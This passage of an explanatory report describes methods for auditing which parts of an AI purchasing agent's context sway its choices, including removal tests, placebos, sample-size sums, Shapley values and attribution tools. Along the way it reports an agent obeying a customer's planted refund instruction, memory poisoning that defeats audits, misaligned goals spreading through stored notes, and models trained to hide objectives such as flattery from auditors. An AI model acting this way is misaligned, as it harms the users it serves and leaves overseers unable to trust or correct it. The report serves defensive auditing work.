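If the purchasing agent orders from B in 60% of runs with a wiki page in its context and in 50% without it, the page's effect is 10 percentage points. The agent should use simulated tools in these runs so that it doesn't place real orders.

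Small effects are easiest to see when the suppliers are nearly equal. If B cuts its price from 110 to 105, both suppliers have an expected cost of 110, and an unbiased agent should choose B about half the time. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) reports that when an invented brand had better specifications than a real one, language models recommended the real brand in only 1.7% to 4.6% of trials. The real brand's advantage appeared when the products looked the same, so a test with one clearly superior product would not have revealed it.

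The auditor can also express the effect as an equivalent price cut. In the logit model with a noise setting of 5, raising an agent's chance of choosing B from 50% to 60% has the same effect as cutting B's price by about 2. That wouldn't matter much if A were cheaper by 30, but it could decide many orders where the prices are close.

In a long task, the auditor has to choose a step from which to restart the agent. Shah gives the example of a support agent that reads a customer's planted instruction, decides to give a refund, and issues it one step later. The cause is the decision rather than the step that issued the refund. But restarting from an early step makes the agent redo every later decision, so even an irrelevant early step can seem to matter. Shah therefore looks for the latest step from which a restart still clearly changes the outcome.

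A swap test checks whether the agent is responding to a supplier's name. The auditor swaps the names "A" and "B" throughout the context, including in the delivery records and policies, and changes nothing else. Suppose the agent chose the supplier with B's original records in 60% of runs before the swap and 50% after it. Being named "B" rather than "A" then raises that supplier's selection rate by 10 percentage points. Because the names were swapped in every document, that preference probably comes from the model's training. To test a single document, the auditor can swap the names only in that document.

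Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, ran a similar test on 12 models that searched for products, hotels and research papers. They kept each item's title and content but changed the website it appeared to come from. Every model chose the same items more often when they seemed to come from a website it preferred. In the original searches, these preferences could outweigh quality. The researchers looked at pairs in which one item met one more of the user's requirements than the other and the agent chose only one of them. The agent typically chose the worse item 68% of the time when only the worse item came from a preferred website, compared with 2% when only the better item did.

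Both tests have to control for position, because *A Cue's Hidden Price* found that shopping agents strongly favour the first option. Song and colleagues controlled for it by rotating each list of results until every item had appeared once in every position.

Removing an item also shortens the context, so a placebo test replaces it with neutral text of the same length, like the extra text in the experiments on harmless memories. If the agent chooses B in 60% of runs with the wiki page, 50% without it and 58% with the placebo, most of the effect comes from having more text to read. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) argues that researchers should use such controls whenever they attribute a change inside a model to the content of its examples. The method also works for precedents. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replaced a model's earlier replies with a neutral phrase,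 repeated to match each reply's length.

Length can matter a great deal. In *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025), agents trying to persuade other agents succeeded 65.8% of the time with visible reasoning, 62.3% with meaningless padding of the same length, and 70.9% when they repeated their conclusion.

Neutral text is hard to find. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) gave a model worked solutions to unrelated problems as a placebo, and its accuracy was 16 points lower than with no solutions. Of its 192 wrong answers, 104 matched an answer in the unrelated solutions. A placebo for the purchasing agent should therefore contain no supplier names, prices or recommendations that the agent could copy.

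### How many runs a test needs

Agents vary from run to run, so the auditor needs enough runs to separate a real effect from chance. Suppose the auditor wants to tell a rate of 50% from one of 60%, accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. The usual formula gives the number of runs for each condition:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

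The first two numbers correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. A single removal test therefore takes 770 runs, half with the item and half without it.

Testing 100 items one at a time would take 38,885 runs across 101 conditions, one with the full context and one with each item removed. Even if all 100 items were harmless, the test would probably flag about five by chance. A strict correction for these false positives would require about 916 runs per condition, or over 92,000 in total.

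The auditor could reduce the number of runs by dividing the items into ten groups of ten, removing one group at a time, and then testing the members of any suspicious group individually. Without the strict correction, this takes 4,235 runs for the groups and 3,850 for the ten items in one suspicious group, about a fifth of the original total. Grouping items by author would also show whose text is affecting the orders. But if one item in a group shifts orders toward A and another shifts them toward B, their effects may cancel out and the group will look harmless.

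Another design leaves out a random half of the items in every run. After 770 runs, each item has been present about 385 times and absent about as often, so the same runs provide a rough test of all 100 items. This works well if the items' effects simply add up, but it measures each item's effect in a half-empty context, which may differ from its effect in the full one.

The runs should cover many different orders, because repeating one bracket purchase 385 times would show little about how the agent buys steel. Adding new tasks to Khatri's underpowered test of instruction files would have helped far more than repeating the same ones.

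In *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context*, Usman (2026) tried a shorter test for identifying which decisions are easy to influence through context. Language models read five documents favouring office work or five favouring remote work, then made six decisions about a company's policies. Usman used the difference between the two sets of decisions to predict the effect of 45 other documents. Three models not used to design the test gave 18 combinations of model and decision. The short test flagged nine as easy to influence, and all nine were, but it missed four others that were also easy to influence.

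A positive result from such a test is therefore a good reason to investigate, but a negative one doesn't prove that an agent is safe. The study covered a single topic and used model-written documents. In three agents based on GPT-5.6, none of the 45 documents had a statistically significant effect on its own, so the danger may be smaller for stronger agents.

### Texts that duplicate each other

Removing one item at a time can miss text with a large effect. Suppose a wiki line and a memory note both recommend B, but A is cheaper overall at the original prices. The agent orders from B at these rates.

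| Text in the context | Orders from B |
|---|---|
| Neither | 20% |
| Wiki line only | 70% |
| Memory note only | 60% |
| Both | 75% |

Together, the two texts raise the rate by 55 points. But removing the wiki line alone lowers it by 15 points, from 75% to 60%, and removing the note alone lowers it by 5. An auditor who tried only these two removals would account for 20 of the 55 points and might decide that neither text mattered much.

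This is a common problem with documents. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied questions about long documents that state the necessary fact more than once. When a model had answered a question correctly, they hid the passage that the benchmark listed as the source. In 41% to 56% of cases, depending on the model, the answer stayed correct but became wrong once they had hidden every copy of the fact. The lowest figure was for GPT-6.1 Sol, the newest of the four models. Each figure comes from only 25 to 32 questions, but the effect was large for all four models.

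A context layer probably contains even more duplicates, since notes and summaries restate other documents. Yuan and colleagues built a program that looks for passages stating the same fact and hides them together. For three models, this had 78% of the effect of hiding every copy the researchers had identified. Hiding every passage with the same key words or numbers removed the answer at least as well but hid three times as much of the document.

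Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide a joint effect among the items that produced it. The auditor imagines adding the items to the context in every possible order and averages what each one contributes when it is added. The wiki line adds 50 points if it comes first and 15 if it comes second. The note adds 40 points if it comes first and 5 if it comes second.

Wiki line: (50 + 15) / 2 = 32.5 points

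Memory note: (40 + 5) / 2 = 22.5 points

The shares add up to 55, the full effect. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) explains that this is the only rule that meets four standard conditions. Three of them are that the shares add up to the total, that items with identical contributions get equal shares, and that an item that never contributes gets nothing.

Shapley values also correct the opposite error, in which single removals assign too much responsibility. In the earlier example, the delay reports and the note on lateness led to an order from B only when both were present, so removing either one brings the order back to A. Single removals would therefore make each text look fully responsible, for a total of 200%, while Shapley values give each half. Shah tested a sampling method for estimating these values on an artificial process in which most failures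 happened only because two steps had both gone wrong. The method gave those steps 0.44 and 0.45, close to the correct 0.455 each, and gave an irrelevant third step almost nothing.

A manager deciding what to delete needs the removal results, including those for deleting several items at once, because a Shapley value doesn't predict the effect of deleting a text. The wiki line's share is 32.5 points, but deleting it would lower orders from B by only 15, because the note would still be there. The Shapley values are more useful for deciding how much responsibility each author bears.

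They also require many runs. Ten items have 1,024 possible combinations, and testing each one 385 times would take nearly 400,000 runs. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) finds that exact calculation is feasible only for small numbers of documents. For larger collections, auditors can sample some of the possible orders, as Shah does, or treat clusters of similar documents as single items.

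Duplicates can defeat an audit of an agent's memory. In an unrelated paper also called *MemAudit*, Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026) tried to find memories that an attacker had planted. They replayed harmful actions with one memory missing at a time, then deleted the memories that seemed most responsible. With GPT-4o answering questions, this reduced the attack's success rate from 70% to 32%. Adding a check for memories that contradicted similar ones reduced it to zero. But even with both checks, the attack succeeded 60% of the time when planted memories made up a quarter of the store, and 90% of the time when they made up half. There were then enough planted memories to support one another, so removing one changed little and none of them looked out of place. The models are old, but newer ones wouldn't fix this, because the problem comes from the number of matching entries.

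### Tracing an action back to its source

Context attribution is the task of finding which parts of the context led a model to a particular output. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this from finding text that supports the output. A delivery report might support an order from B even if the agent's choice depended on a memory note.

ContextCite removes random sets of sentences and records how likely the model is to repeat its original response each time. It then fits a formula in which each sentence adds to or subtracts from that likelihood, with most sentences contributing nothing. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences. It needs so few runs because only a handful of sentences usually matter and because a probability is more informative than a single choice. But companies that rent a model often can't get these probabilities, so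 they must count choices over hundreds of runs. When Yuan and colleagues applied ContextCite to facts with several copies, it also split the credit among the copies, so the listed source received only about a third of the usual score.

Researchers have since developed methods for agents, whose contexts also include past actions and tool results. The accuracy figures vary widely because the tests differ.

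| Method | Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A language model reads the transcript (2025) | Find the step that caused a failure | About 14% |
| Reveal the history gradually, then remove sentences (January 2026) | Find a sentence behind an action, in eight constructed cases | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the transcript (September 2026) | Find the source of one aspect of an action, 1,041 questions | 60.4% |
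| Three small models rank the parts of the history (September 2026) | The same 1,041 questions | 64.5% |

The 14% is the best result that Shah cites from Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of agent failures. The 94% comes from *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Its method adds the history one piece at a time to find which piece makes the agent's eventual action much more likely, then removes sentences from that piece. In one case, the researchers had told a financial assistant to value extreme frugality, but it recommended a $1,000 chair. The method traced this to a user's earlier report that an expensive laptop had paid for itself, which the assistant had treated as a precedent for spending.

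*Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) points out that one action can have several sources. If an agent cancels a flight booking, the airline's policy may explain why it cancelled, while an earlier message from the user explains which booking it chose. The paper's method therefore starts from a specific question. Small open models estimate which parts of the history most affect the choice between the actual action and an alternative. If the small models rank different sources as most likely, another model chooses among their top candidates. The method needs no access to the model that acted. It also takes much less computation than removal, needing three passes through each small model instead of 41 to 64.

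Even so, it picks the wrong source about a third of the time. On the Who&When failures, it found the right step in only 24% of computer-generated cases and 16% of hand-made ones, although it did better than earlier methods on both.

These scores also measure agreement with people's judgments about the history. Qian and colleagues had five people mark the sentences most likely to have contributed to each action, and Liu and colleagues used labels that a model drafted and people checked. If a harmless-looking sentence caused an action, the labels could be wrong, and a method that found the real cause would then score lower. Liu and colleagues say they trace the visible basis for an action, not its cause inside the model. An auditor can use such a method to produce a short list of likely causes, then check them with removal tests.

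*TRACE* (2026) uses fewer resources by asking a language model to find the source of a failure from the agent's written reasoning, tool calls and tool results. This works if the agent mentions the document it relied on, but it could easily miss an influence the agent doesn't mention, and agents' accounts of their own priorities have been unreliable.

### Hidden objectives in models and in documents

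Auditors have also searched for objectives inside models. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) explains that the researchers used an exploitable reward model, a program that scores answers during training and has flaws the language model can learn to exploit. Three teams could examine the model's internal workings and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed. Access seems to have helped, though a comparison of four teams can't rule out differences in skill or luck.

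Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues later ran a much larger test with AI auditors in *AuditBench* (2026). They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and to avoid admitting it. An auditing agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and could make up to ten guesses. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts when it could only converse with the model. The best additional tool raised this to 58%. It used a helper model to write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue, and didn't require access to the suspect model's internals. Tools that examined the internals helped with some models but did worse overall than the best conversational tools. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger auditor might use these tools better.

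Auditing a context layer is easier in one respect, because the auditor can read all of it. Anyone who opens the file can see a line such as "prefer B", and a company can examine its own documents without help from the model's developer. The three successful teams had a similar advantage because they could search the training data.

But the auditor can't tell what effect a text has just by reading it, as the experiments with agents' notes and product reviews showed. An instruction to "prefer B" might have no effect because the agent never retrieves it, while an ordinary page of past orders might change hundreds of purchases. So the auditor also has to run tests. If an agent still favours B after the auditor has removed all the suspect text, the preference may come from its training, and an audit of the context can't uncover that.

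### What an audit can miss

True but selective material passes most checks. Yang and colleagues point out that answer quality is often measured by whether the answer agrees with the retrieved documents, so an agent that faithfully repeats one-sided evidence can score highly. Comparing the collection with an outside record would reveal the imbalance, but only if such a record exists.

An effect can also be spread over so many items that each item's share is too small to detect. Suppose 50 reports each raise the rate of orders from B by half a percentage point, from a starting rate of 50%. Detecting one report's effect would take about 157,000 runs per condition. Removing all 50 would lower the rate from 75% to 50%, which the auditor could detect with about 55 runs per condition. That would show that the collection favours B, but the auditor would have no single report to correct and perhaps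 no single author to question. The remedy would be to change how the company collects reports.

Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* that auditing the memory reduced the spread of misaligned goals from one agent to another through stored notes but did not end it.

An audit also needs a standard for deciding which influences are improper, and people in the company may disagree about it. Suppose the finance director has approved paying up to 15 more for B, and a plant manager thinks this wastes money. The removal test can show that the policy moves 40% of the plant's orders to B, and the auditor can calculate what that costs. Neither figure shows whether punctuality is worth the price. Usman similarly notes that measuring how far documents shift an agent's decision doesn't show which decision is right. The auditor can report the approval and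 the plant manager's objection, but the company's managers have to resolve the dispute.
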